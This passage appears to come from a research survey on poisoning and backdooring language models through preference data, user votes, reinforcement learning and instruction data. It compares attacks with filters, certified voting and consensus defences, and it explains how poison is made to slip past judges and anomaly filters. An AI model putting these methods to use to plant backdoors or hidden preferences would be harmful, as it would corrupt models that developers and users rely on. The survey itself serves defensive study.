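If the logarithm is natural, a poison rate of 0.1 per cent raises f by about a sixth, from a base of only 0.06 per cent. f rises steeply at higher rates, where each extra percentage point multiplies it by nearly five. The equation is only a rough guide. At a poison rate of 3 per cent, it predicts a share of about 6 per cent, but the main test found an increase of 65 points.

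A model can learn a poisoned preference without acting on it much. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes training in which 10 per cent of the comparisons favoured answers hostile to AI. The models learned to rate these answers higher, but the preference carried over only partly to what they wrote. This can happen because the training compares two answers at a time. An answer can become ten times as likely as its rival and still be rare among everything the model might write.

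Some raters cannot write requests. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes attackers who can add new comparisons from those who can only reverse existing ones, much as Huang and colleagues separated insertion from alteration. A rater who can only reverse comparisons cannot plant a trigger that the requests do not already contain. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calculates the lowest cost of steering a reward model to a chosen target by reversing comparisons. That is at best a lower limit on the cost of changing a chatbot, because much of the poisoning's effect on Rando and Tramèr's reward models did not carry over to their finished models.

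### Votes from ordinary users

Chatbot users can often give an answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and some developers train on these votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only send prompts and vote on the answers. The attacker cannot write the answer that receives the vote, so the prompt has to get the model to produce a falsehood some of the time. In the paper, the prompt asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and the attacker approves the false one whenever it appears.

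They simulated the votes and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 of them, including 200 from the attacker. The training method, KTO, learns from votes on single answers and needs neither pairs of answers nor a reward model. One set of votes concerned an invented animal. The model chose the false description in 5 per cent of multiple-choice questions before training and in 51 or 65 per cent afterwards, depending on how the attacker phrased the requests. Those requests asked for a random choice and the test questions did not, so the effect had spread beyond the kind of request the attacker voted on.

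The results were much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. False claims about the animal and about financial news had no effect with up to 5,000 votes, even when 40 per cent were poisoned. With 10,000 votes, half of them poisoned, false claims appeared in 16 per cent of answers. Insecure code was the exception, with the planted flaw appearing in 60 per cent of the model's answers after 200 poisoned votes. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than to make it contradict what it has learned.

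They also describe direct preference optimization as having comparable effects, but report only 11 per cent for multiple choice and 5 per cent for written answers. The danger from votes therefore seems to depend heavily on the training method and the attacker's goal.

A single person could easily cast 200 votes, but if the developer trained on only one vote in a hundred, an attacker would need to cast about 20,000 to get 200 into the training set. Harmful votes can also come from users who aren't attackers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user responded positively after getting a model to break its safety rules. The user may simply have been pleased, but training on that feedback would still have reinforced the unsafe behavior.

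### Spam reports and ratings

A mail service that retrains a shared filter on its users' spam reports faces a similar problem, because it has to learn from the judgements of people it cannot vouch for. Somebody with many accounts could report a competitor's newsletters until the filter blocked them. Honest reports about the same newsletters would counteract the false ones.

In the attacks on SpamBayes, the attacker wrote the messages and an honest user labelled them correctly. When people vote on a chatbot's responses, the model writes the text and the voters supply the labels, so a dishonest voter can mislabel a response without tricking anyone else.

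Two features of preference training have no close counterpart in the spam filter. SpamBayes learned directly from its user's labels, whereas a chatbot learns from a reward model trained on raters' judgements. This model weakens small amounts of poison, but it also keeps scoring new answers long after the raters have finished. One judgement can also spread further. A spam report changed only the scores of the words in that message, but Rando and Tramèr's backdoor, once it took hold, worked on harmful requests that the attacker had never written. Reinforcement learning made their attack harder but also more powerful when it succeeded, since instruction tuning alone on the same poisoned data did not produce such a general backdoor.

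### Rewards without raters

For tasks such as mathematics, developers can have a program check the answers instead of collecting preference judgements. This kind of training has no preferences to poison, so Sanderson and colleagues considered it essentially safe from preference poisoning, but an attacker can still supply the tasks. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports using 200 poisoned samples to plant a backdoor in this kind of training.

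Clean rewards can strengthen poison planted at an earlier stage of training. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned instruction examples to teach two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, to consult an outside tool that the attacker controls. After instruction tuning, the models did so at most 0.2 per cent of the time. The developer's reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers, which the tool always gave, so the training also reinforced consulting it. The rate rose to 40–98 per cent on tasks like those in training and 13–30 per cent on new ones.

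The attacker could also use the tool's replies to train the models in other behaviors, such as favoring a brand, and these behaviors persisted when the models no longer called the tool. Lai and colleagues did not change the reinforcement learning itself. A developer who tested the model just before reinforcement learning would have seen almost no sign of the attack.

Clean preference training penalised the behaviour that Sanderson and colleagues planted and nearly erased it, whereas Lai and colleagues' backdoor helped the model earn its reward. But this second kind of attack requires more of the attacker, who has to run a tool that outperforms the model, and it works only if the developer lets the model use that tool during training.

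### Whether the count or the share matters

Studies of instruction data disagree about whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters more. Souly and colleagues found that the number decided the outcome almost regardless of the amount of clean data. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found that the share mattered instead. They instructed a model to love a certain subject, such as Catholicism, had it write short answers to ordinary requests, and removed every answer that visibly referred to the subject. Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to name that subject as their favourite. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 as with 4,000 among 10,000, a share of 40 per cent in both cases.

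Both results may be right if clean data dilutes poison only where it overlaps with the poison, as the centroid formula suggested. Souly and colleagues used a trigger that never appeared in the clean examples. Draganov and colleagues hid their poison in the general character of ordinary answers, and every clean answer to an ordinary request also trains that character.

When models are trained on votes without a reward model, the effect of poisoning seems to depend on the number of poisoned votes rather than their share, at least in multiple-choice tests. Hillel and colleagues found that 100 poisoned votes on false financial news still worked when they added 10,000 ordinary ones. The model chose the false headline 73 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent without poison. They suspect that ordinary votes on other subjects do not counteract the poisoned ones. But at these amounts the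 model hardly ever produced false news in its own writing, so the finding may not apply to what users would read.

These experiments do not show whether poisoning a reward model depends on the number of poisoned comparisons or on their proportion of the dataset. Rando and Tramèr kept the dataset the same size, so 0.5 per cent always meant 212 comparisons. Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate within a fixed dataset.

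Rando and Tramèr argue that, for the finished model, the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of times the model encounters it. Poisoning 3 per cent of the data failed after one pass of reinforcement learning and worked after two, but less well than poisoning 5 per cent did after one. Two passes at 3 per cent show the model more poisoned requests than one pass at 5 per cent, so they should have worked better if only the number of encounters counted. Yet the second pass did turn a failure into a success, so the number of encounters also has some effect. The comparison is imperfect because the second pass repeated old requests, which is not the same as adding new ones.

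The poisoned share may well matter at this stage, because every harmful request without the trigger trains the model to refuse, and the trigger has to override that training on requests that are otherwise the same. A direct test would keep the 2,130 reversed comparisons that produced a backdoor and double the clean ones, lowering the poisoned share to about 2.6 per cent. If the backdoor survived in the finished model, a larger preference dataset would offer much less protection than the 5 per cent figure implies.

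## Finding and removing poison before training

In security research, sanitization means finding and removing suspect items before training. Nobody knows in advance which items are poisoned, so a filter has to rely on a property that distinguishes them. Early filters relied on attacks being brief or doing measurable harm, and many later ones relied on poison looking unusual. Attackers can often avoid all three properties.

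### Votes between slices of time

Anomaly detectors need clean traffic to learn from, but real traffic contains attacks, and there is too much of it to check by hand. *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) proposed a way to clean it automatically. They observed that a particular attack usually appears for only a short time, because operators soon patch or disconnect the machines a worm has infected.

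They therefore cut the training traffic into slices of about three hours and trained a small detector on each. All these detectors then judged every packet, a small unit of network traffic. In the simplest version, a packet's score is the share of detectors that flag it:

score = detectors that flag the packet / all detectors

Cretu and colleagues dropped every packet with a score above a threshold V and trained the final detector on the rest. A detector whose own slice contained an attack may accept that attack as normal, but the others should outvote it. If all the others flag it, the vote removes the attack whenever

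share of slices that contain the attack < 1 − V

With V at 0.35, an attack can be present in almost 65 per cent of the slices and still lose the vote.

They tried this on 500 hours of traffic to three servers, which included real attacks on forum software. They took the slices from the first 300 hours, trained the final detector on the next 100, and tested it on the last 100. The table shows the share of attack packets caught by two existing detectors, Anagram and Payl, which both examine short sequences of bytes.

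| Server | Anagram, raw data | Anagram, after the vote | Payl, raw data | Payl, after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| www1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 76.8% |
| www | 0% | 100% | 40% | 61% |
| lists | 0% | 100% | 64.2% | 86.5% |

Anagram detected no attacks at first because its training data already contained them. After the vote, its false positive rate stayed below 0.4 per cent. Payl's false positive rate rose to 6.6 and 10.4 per cent on two servers and fell from 64.1 to 2.4 per cent on the third.

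These attacks had entered the data by accident. To simulate deliberate poisoning, Cretu and colleagues put one attack packet into every slice and into the data for the final detector. Anagram's detection rate dropped from 100 per cent to between 29 and 38 per cent, but its false positives did not increase, so an operator would have had no warning. For the attacker, spreading packets over time matters more than sending many of them. A slow campaign such as the Boiling Frog attack also breaks the assumption that attacks appear in only a few slices.

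The persistent attack also has to repeat many of the same byte sequences to survive the vote. When the researchers put 20 differently scrambled pieces of attack code into each slice, the vote still removed them all from the final training data, because too few of their byte sequences matched. Language models are probably more vulnerable, since they can learn one behaviour from many differently worded examples.

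To deal with persistent attacks, Cretu and colleagues had the three sites exchange models of the traffic they had rejected, since an attack that saturates one site's data may be brief or absent elsewhere. When only one site was poisoned, the exchange raised detection from about 50 per cent to 100 per cent. The faster of two versions took under half a minute but at least roughly doubled false positives at each site, because traffic that is ordinary at one site can be unusual at another. The slower version avoided this increase by rechecking the training packets, which took between 11 and 33 minutes. Both versions fail if the attacker can saturate every site at once, and a dishonest participant could make the others discard legitimate traffic.

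### Measuring the harm each item does

Reject On Negative Impact, the defence that stopped the dictionary attack on SpamBayes but not the focused attack, does not depend on timing. For each new message, Barreno and colleagues trained the filter on a small set of existing mail, once with the message and once without it. They compared how well the two versions classified a quiz set of messages with known labels. Since a harmless message can also lower accuracy slightly, they measured the effect of 50 ordinary messages too. They rejected a new message if its effect was more than three standard deviations worse than the median effect of those 50.

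When dictionary-attack emails containing every possible word made up 1 per cent of the inbox, an undefended filter classified only 4.6 per cent of legitimate mail correctly, compared with 95 per cent for a defended one. The damage was easy to see because each training set had only 100 messages, so a single dictionary email had a large effect on almost everything in the quiz set.

The quiz set contains no messages much like the focused attack's target, so the defence rejected only 7 per cent of the attack emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words. It rejected 25 per cent when the attacker had guessed all of them, because more of the guessed words also appeared in the quiz messages. Even then, only 21 per cent of the targets reached the inbox.

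The defence also rejected about 3 per cent of ordinary messages. This reduced the filter's accuracy on legitimate mail from 97 to 95 per cent, but raised the share of spam it caught from 80 to 87 per cent. Training took roughly a hundred times as long. Barreno and colleagues warn that the defence might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which the filter most needs to learn from.

This test would also miss a backdoor in a language model unless the quiz set contained the trigger. Even then, adding one document at a time would probably show no effect, since Souly and colleagues could not plant their backdoor with 100 poisoned documents. Retraining a large model for each of billions of web pages is also infeasible.

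### Comparing signatures with stored traffic

Testing for harm takes less computation with signature generators. To stop an allergy attack, a defender can try each new signature on stored normal traffic and discard it if it matches too much of that traffic. Chung and Mok's two advanced attacks of 2007 get past this check.

This check can miss harmful signatures because a stored sample doesn't include every legitimate request. If a news site puts the date in the address of every page, for example, tomorrow's addresses aren't in the sample, so a signature that blocks them passes the check and starts causing damage the next day. A signature that blocks a rare request also passes, because it matches too little stored traffic to exceed the limit, and many such signatures could together block a large part of a site. Updating the sample often would help with new pages, but recent traffic may include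 the attacker's own.

### Poison designed to look normal

Most later filters look for training items that differ from the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five of these on linear classifiers. Each filter gives every item a score and discards the highest-scoring ones, for instance the top 5 per cent of each class. The scores measure different kinds of strangeness:

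- distance from the average of the item's class
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class averages
- how badly a model trained on all the data fits the item
- how much of the item lies outside the main directions of the data, as in the PCA detector
- distance to the item's fifth-nearest neighbour

Earlier poisoning attacks failed against these filters, so Koh and colleagues designed attacks that took the filters into account. An attacker can easily evade a filter based on neighbours by placing several poisoned items close together, so that each has near neighbours. A few items have less effect on filters based on averages. Against those filters, the attack searches for the most harmful items that would still pass.

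In one poisoning method, the attacker first chooses a bad classifier that still fits the training data well. The attacker then looks for poison items that this classifier fits closely and that would lead the defender to learn it. A filter that discards badly fitted items will therefore keep the poison.

With the filters in place, adding 3 per cent poison raised the error rate from 3 to 24 per cent on spam detection and from 12 to 29 per cent on film reviews. These experiments favoured the attacker, who had the clean training data, the test data and full knowledge of the defender's method. Koh and colleagues considered only automatic filters, and acknowledge that a human expert might find some of the poisoned items odd.

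This poison looked normal to the filters, but it increased errors eightfold, which a developer with a trustworthy test set would notice. The focused attack used strange-looking emails but affected only one future message, so its harm was harder to notice. A backdoor planted through ordinary prose can look normal and also do harm that is hard to notice.

### Filters for web text

Developers of language models already filter web text, mostly to improve the model rather than to stop attackers. Quality filters remove pages that look garbled, repetitive or badly written, so they should catch many pages of random tokens. But Graf and colleagues found that a short poisoned comment on an ordinary page hardly affects the filter's result for that page.

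Deduplication removes pages or long passages that occur many times. It limits an attacker who copies the same text onto thousands of sites, but not one who uses a language model to reword each copy. The declarations in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, for example, came in 50 writing styles. Checks on file hashes cannot detect poison that was already there when the maintainers computed the hashes.

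A developer can also have a language model judge whether each training example is suspicious. Draganov and colleagues tested such a judge on instruction data from earlier attacks, alongside a filter that flags words that appear much more often than in a reference dataset. Both caught every poisoned example in a set with a conspicuous made-up trigger. The judge also flagged 6 per cent of the clean examples, while the word filter flagged none.

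On a subtler dataset, about Israeli dishes, the word filter caught none of the poison, while a judge given a description of the attack caught all of it. The judge also caught all the poison in two sets of multiple-choice questions whose answers concealed a code, again when the researchers had explained the code. These filters are therefore useful against poison that contains something identifiable, especially if the developer knows what to look for.

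### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues' attack, *Phantom Transfer*, hides a preference in short, ordinary answers and leaves very little to identify. For example, in the dataset that promotes the United Kingdom, a request to explain what an API is gets the answer "A software intermediary."

The researchers report testing 11 defences, including a control that removed a random tenth of the data. Some had unrealistic advantages. One judge received the target's name, a description of the attack and examples. A word filter compared the data with a clean version of the same dataset, and a classifier was trained on actual poison for the same four targets.

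None of the judges or word filters caught more than 6 per cent of the poisoned examples, about the rate at which they wrongly flagged clean ones. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the attacker's subject as its favourite after training on the filtered data; models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Subject | Random removal | Informed word filter | Informed judge | Every answer rewritten | Classifier trained on the poison |
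|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 68% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 84% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 57% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 34% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

Rewriting cut the attack's success by more than half for three of the four subjects, so Draganov and colleagues understate its effect when they describe the reductions from the informed judge and from rewriting as marginal. But rewriting did not work reliably. The attack's success rose for the United Kingdom, and on the larger GPT-4.1 the preference for Catholicism fell only from 64 to 44 per cent. The trained classifier stopped one attack completely and had no effect on another. Four further filters, which looked for unusual examples in a numerical representation of the text, all failed.

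The experiment's design partly explains the judge's failure. When creating the poison, the researchers ran the same judging model three times on each example and discarded anything it rated as even slightly favourable to the subject. A real attacker could do the same with any filter that is publicly available or easy to imitate.

The more important limitation is that all the examples in these datasets were poisoned, so a filter would have had to reject nearly everything. The results apply best to a dishonest supplier of a whole dataset and are weak evidence about a stranger who contributes a few examples to a large collection. A version with a trigger, in which half the examples were poisoned, also survived the informed judge and rewriting.

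Draganov and colleagues recommend checking where data comes from, examining datasets as a whole, and testing the model after training, including its internal workings. When they asked finished models direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", a judge reported a problem in every test of the ordinary attack, but also in 30 per cent of tests of a clean model. Questioning worked much less well when the planted preference depended on a trigger. An automated auditing program barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones.

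### Votes with a guarantee

Another approach limits how much any one training item can affect the result, so that nobody has to recognise the poison. Levine and Feizi (2020) did this for image classifiers in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. They divided the training set into separate parts, trained one model on each, and used the models' most common answer.

A fixed calculation on the item itself, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, determines which part it goes into. Adding a poisoned image therefore changes only one part and can affect only one vote. This gives a certified defence, meaning one with a proof that no attack below a certain size can change a given answer:

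number of poisoned items tolerated = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

If the runner-up would win a tie, the margin is one vote smaller. If 100 models vote 70 to 30, nineteen poisoned items can change the count to 51 to 49 at most, so the answer stays the same. The proof assumes the worst case, in which one poisoned item gives the attacker complete control of a model.

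Levine and Feizi could guarantee that, for at least half the test images, the answer would stay the same even if an attacker added more than 500 images to a training set of 60,000 handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs for training, the guarantee held for nine added images. Photographs are harder to classify, so each model probably needs more data, which leaves fewer models to vote and more disagreement among them.

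Levine and Feizi's method resembles the time slicing that Cretu and colleagues used in 2008. Cretu's group used the vote to discard packets and then trained a single detector, so they had to assume that an attack reached only a limited share of the slices. Levine and Feizi discard nothing and can calculate how many parts of the training data an attack would have to reach to change each answer, but they have to run every model for each answer.

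*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poisoned data. The guarantee holds whether or not the poison looks unusual or harms ordinary performance.

More clean data helps voting defences, although it often didn't help in the experiments on poison counts. If each model needs n examples to be accurate, a training set of N examples can support about N/n models, so the number of poisoned items the vote can tolerate grows with N. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that no defence can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If that is right, voting gives close to the best possible guarantee, as long as the models learn from as few examples as possible.

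### Guarantees for language models

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer, a language model produces a sequence of tokens, and changing an early token can change all the later ones. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on each token before any model generates the next one. The protection against changes to a whole passage is limited by the protection of its least secure token.

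They also distinguish between preventing any change to the output and preventing a particular harmful output. The second is often more useful, because an attacker who only changes "You should" to "To" has achieved nothing. It is also easier to guarantee, since the attacker must gather enough votes for one specific token.

In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of choosing software tools into 500 parts, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each, and had the models vote on which tool to use. For the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, about 0.5 per cent, to change the vote to a different valid tool. The vote picked the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model before fine-tuning. But an answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, while a single model took 0.3 seconds. Running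 the models in parallel is faster but requires far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54 per cent and the median number of examples an attacker would have to poison fell to at least 163.

Guarantees for free-form text were much shorter. With 20 models trained on preference data, the basic vote could guarantee only about the first six tokens against one poisoned comparison, and less than one token on average against nine. A better voting method extended the guarantee against one poisoned comparison to about eight tokens.

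The defence worked better in practice than these guarantees suggest. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10 per cent of the preference data with an attack from *PoisonBench*. In the worst case, the attack success rate was 48.9 per cent for a single model and 5.7 per cent for 20 voting models. Voting reduced the attack's success in all 24 comparisons. Each of the 20 models presumably received about the same share of poisoned examples as the single model, but only a twentieth as many. This suggests the number of poisoned examples matters, although each model also received less training overall.

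These guarantees cover only the fine-tuning data. Every model in the vote started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor from pretraining would be present in all of them. Extending the guarantees to pretraining would be extremely expensive, because guaranteeing an answer against 250 poisoned documents would require at least 501 separately pretrained models that all agreed. If 22 trillion tokens of pretraining data were split evenly among them, each model would learn from about 44 billion.

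Dividing the data among far fewer models might still stop many attacks. If a developer used ten, each would get about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' attack, probably too few to plant the backdoor. If controlling one model takes 100 to 250 documents, an attacker would need 600 to 1,500 to control six of the ten, even if they could choose which model each document reached. No proof guarantees this protection, and each model would train on only a tenth of the data, so the method might be better suited to a small model that checks a larger one's actions than to the larger model itself.

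### Agreement between suppliers

*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses several models during training but only one afterwards. It is for developers who buy examples of the same task from several suppliers. Examples from independent suppliers should all teach the intended skill, but any poison or accidental side effect should differ between suppliers.

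The developer trains a separate teacher model on each supplier's data. The teachers then jointly write new answers to the training requests, and a fresh copy of the original model trains on those. The simplest rule for choosing the next token is

probability of a token ∝ lowest probability that any teacher gives it

Suppose one teacher begins 95 per cent of its answers with "Eagle:" and another begins 95 per cent with "Topaz:". Each teacher is very unlikely to use the other's prefix, so the lower of the two teachers' probabilities for each prefix is close to zero. Ordinary opening words together have only about 5 per cent of the probability under each teacher, but they receive nearly all of it once the rule rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

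Narang and colleagues tested this with two teachers that had these prefixes and had also learned to end every answer with a joke. The joke stood for the useful skill. The final model kept the joke in 94.1 per cent of 320 answers and never used either prefix. This single model replaces the group of teachers, so users don't have to wait for a vote.

They also tried an attack closely related to *Phantom Transfer*, in which a model's hidden preference for pandas or eagles passes to another model through sequences of numbers. Against this attack they used a stricter rule, which keeps a change from the original model only if all the teachers changed in the same direction. The final model kept the joke in 86.2 per cent of answers, and its combined preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points above the original model's. The rule works even if nothing in the number sequences looks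 suspicious.

In a more practical test, four teachers learned to recognise what a user wanted, and between one and three of them also learned to give dangerous medical advice. The final models recognised what the user wanted about 87 per cent of the time, against 65.8 per cent for the original model, and gave bad advice in 2.5 to 5 per cent of medical answers. A single clean teacher was enough to block most of the harm, because the rule required all four to agree.

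That strictness can also remove useful skills. When only three of four suppliers taught the joke, the strict minimum rule removed it. Requiring agreement from any three teachers restored the joke in most answers, but it also let bad medical advice through. With one, two and three bad teachers, the group gave bad advice in 1, 13 and 36 of 80 answers, respectively. A developer therefore has to guess how many suppliers might share the same poison.

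One attacker posing as several suppliers could create the agreement the method relies on, and Narang and colleagues have not tested it against suppliers who design their data with the rule in mind. The developer also has to know who supplied each example, which is realistic for purchased datasets but not for web text, where one person can own many domains or comment on thousands of pages. The method also can't remove a backdoor introduced during pretraining, because all the teachers and the final model start from the same pretrained model.

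## Which early ideas were cited and which were found again

A resemblance between two papers is weak evidence that one influenced the other. In 2017, Chen and colleagues tried to remove their own poisoned images by discarding the 5 per cent of images farthest from the average of the whole training set, but this removed none of them. Their filter is essentially a centroid detector, but distance from an average is so common a tool that they could have thought of using it themselves. Reference lists are better evidence because they show which earlier work the researchers acknowledged, and the sentence around each citation usually indicates what they used it for.

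The table covers six papers from 2012 to 2026. "Early work" here means research from 2006 to 2011 on poisoning and defending detectors, signature generators and spam filters.

| Later paper | Early work it cites | What for |
|---|---|---|
| *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) | Barreno and colleagues (2006, 2010), Nelson and colleagues (2008), Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), Kloft and Laskov (2010) | Predecessors; the term "causative"; the use of substitute training data |
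| Gu and colleagues (2017) | Newsome and colleagues (2006), Chung and Mok (2006, 2007), Huang and colleagues (2011) | A short history of attacks on learned detectors; a taxonomy |
| Chen and colleagues (2017) | Barreno and colleagues (2006) | One of eleven works cited together as earlier research on poisoning |
| Koh and colleagues (2018) | Cretu and colleagues (2008), Nelson and colleagues (2008), Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), Barreno and colleagues (2010) | The term "data sanitization"; two defences; the term "indiscriminate" |
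| Souly and colleagues (2025) | None | |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) | None | |

No early paper appears in more than two of these lists, and Perdisci and colleagues' paper on decoy messages appears in none. The two backdoor papers of 2017 describe very similar attacks but cite none of the same early papers.

The oldest reference on poisoning in the two most recent papers is Chen and colleagues' 2017 paper. A reader can still trace the citations back to the detectors, because Chen and colleagues cite the 2006 taxonomy. Both recent papers also cite Rando and Tramèr, who cite the support vector machine paper, which cites the work on the centroid and PCA detectors. Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando worked on both recent papers, so the two reference lists are not independent evidence of a trend.

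### The people and surveys that carried the ideas

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* is the clearest case of inheritance, because two of its three authors had worked on the detector research. Blaine Nelson had worked on the centroid, SpamBayes and PCA attacks with a group at the University of California, Berkeley. Pavel Laskov had analysed the centroid detector with Marius Kloft. By 2012 both were at the University of Tübingen, where they worked with Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari on support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible gap.

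The 2012 attack also solved a problem that Laskov's earlier work with Kloft had left open. A detector that uses a kernel to draw a complicated boundary compares inputs in an abstract space that the attacker cannot reach directly. Kloft and Laskov could calculate where in that space a poisoned point should lie, but not which real input would land there. The 2012 attack solved this by adjusting the input itself.

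Nelson or Laskov co-wrote all five of the early works this paper cites, which may explain why its account of earlier research is too narrow. It says that researchers had previously studied poisoning "only for simple anomaly detection methods", which leaves out attacks on signature generators and even Nelson's own attack on SpamBayes. Nelson knew about the attacks on signature generators, having co-written the 2011 paper by Huang and colleagues that classified them.

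Later papers cited the Berkeley group's taxonomy more widely than its experiments. Four papers in the table cite early work, and all four cite at least one of the taxonomy's three versions, from 2006, 2010 and 2011. Only two of them cite the experiments on SpamBayes or the PCA detector.

Two longer works made this research easier to find. In 2018, Biggio and Fabio Roli argued in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, that the study of attacks on machine learning began well before deep learning, with work on spam filters in 2004. In 2019, four members of the Berkeley group collected their centroid, spam and PCA studies in a textbook, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Gu and colleagues had already sketched a similar history in 2017, from spam filters to Polygraph and Autograph. The 2025 and 2026 papers cite neither *Wild Patterns* nor the textbook.

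### What a missing citation can prove

An author may know earlier work and still not cite it. Dawn Song co-wrote both the 2006 paper on red herrings and Chen and colleagues' 2017 paper, which does not cite it. Rando cited the support vector machine paper in 2023 but not in papers from 2025 and 2026. Song and Rando may have thought the earlier work too remote to mention.

Leaving out the red herrings led Chen and colleagues to make one claim too strongly. They describe their attacker as the weakest in the poisoning literature because it knows neither the model nor the training data. Newsome and colleagues' "delusive" attacker knew the learning algorithm but, unlike Chen and colleagues' attacker, could not choose the labels of its samples. Each attacker is therefore weaker than the other in one respect.

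A citation can also be weak evidence of influence. Chen and colleagues describe Biggio's attack on support vector machines but cite a different Biggio paper, on poisoning biometric systems. Carlini and colleagues cite more than 40 works in a single sentence about research that assumes the attacker has access, which shows that they knew of those works but not that they took ideas from them.

### From "causative" attacks to backdoors

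In 2006, poisoning a detector so that it misses an intrusion was called a "causative integrity attack". *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* cited the 2010 survey and kept "causative" as the general term, but used "poisoning" for attacks that inject specially made training points, which made the link between the two words explicit. Six years later, Koh and colleagues used plainer terms, dividing attacks into "train-time" and "test-time".

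The term "backdoor" came from software security. Chen and colleagues compare their attack to malicious code that is hidden in a program and lets in anyone with a particular password, so they call the secret input a "key". Gu and colleagues called it a "trigger", the word later researchers use. Chen and colleagues also formally defined the attack success rate and listed the "poisoning sample count" among their basic quantities.

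Some early terms stayed in use but changed meaning. Barreno and colleagues called an attack targeted if it concerned particular inputs. Gu and colleagues call it targeted if the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. Koh and colleagues went back to classifying attacks by inputs and counted every backdoor as targeted. If a sticker makes a network misread any road sign, and any misreading will do, the attack is targeted under Koh and colleagues' definition but untargeted under Gu and colleagues'.

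"Denial of service" has also changed meaning. Koh and colleagues compare it to attacks that raise a model's error rate on ordinary inputs. Souly and colleagues use the term for a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish when a trigger appears but doesn't affect its answers to ordinary inputs. In the 2006 scheme, this would be an availability attack restricted to inputs that contain the trigger. The newer usage makes it easy to mistake a narrow backdoor for general damage to the model.

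Some of the older vocabulary is still in use. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* warns that its poison leaves little for "signature- or anomaly-based filters" to find. Those were the two main approaches to intrusion detection in the early 2000s, and here the terms describe filters for training documents.

### Ideas inherited with a citation

Sanitization has the best-documented history. Koh and colleagues credit Cretu and colleagues with introducing the term to machine learning, and explain how the earlier work used each item's arrival time. Koh and colleagues kept the name and the general aim, but none of the five filters they tested uses arrival time.

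One of those filters discards items that lie outside the main directions of the data, and Koh and colleagues cite the ANTIDOTE paper for it. The citation is a little odd, because that paper's main point was that an attacker can distort those directions, and it proposed a replacement for ordinary PCA. Koh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the filter with a different attack, which hid the poison in a few tight clusters.

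They also cite Nelson and colleagues for Reject On Negative Impact, but object that the method needs data the defender already trusts. A defender who could collect a lot of trusted data could train on that alone. They thought it was still an open question whether a small trusted set would be enough without causing the defender to reject unusual but harmless items.

The assumption that the attacker knows the algorithm can also be traced, although the citations changed. Kloft and Laskov justified it with Kerckhoffs's principle. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* describes it as part of a general method for analysing the security of machine learning. Koh and colleagues call the same idea "security by design" and cite a 2014 paper by Biggio and colleagues, so it probably reached them through Biggio, who had worked with Laskov.

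Several later papers reversed this assumption. The attackers in Chen and colleagues' paper and in the 2026 agent study know neither the model's design nor how the developer will train it. The change makes sense because these researchers were trying to show that an attack is practical.

### Ideas that came back without one

Poison with correct labels is the strongest example of an idea that researchers found again. The worm author in Newsome and colleagues' 2006 paper used it. In 2012, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* named the attacker's control over labels as an important practical limitation, and called for work on how to fool whoever assigns them. By 2018 such attacks were called "clean-label" attacks. Koh and colleagues take the definition from a 2018 paper about images. They describe an attacker who puts poisoned images or emails where the defender will find them,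 then waits for the defender to label them. The worm's author had done the same, but neither the 2012 paper nor Koh and colleagues cite Newsome and colleagues.

A formula also came back. Kearns and Li's theorem of 1993 implies that an attacker who controls a share β of the training data can, in the worst case, force an error rate of about

β / (1 − β)

In a footnote, Koh and colleagues derive the same expression as an upper limit. They argue that if a learner could directly minimise its number of mistakes, an attacker with that share could raise its error rate on the training data by at most this amount. They do not cite Kearns and Li, and they probably worked out the result themselves, since the derivation takes only two lines.

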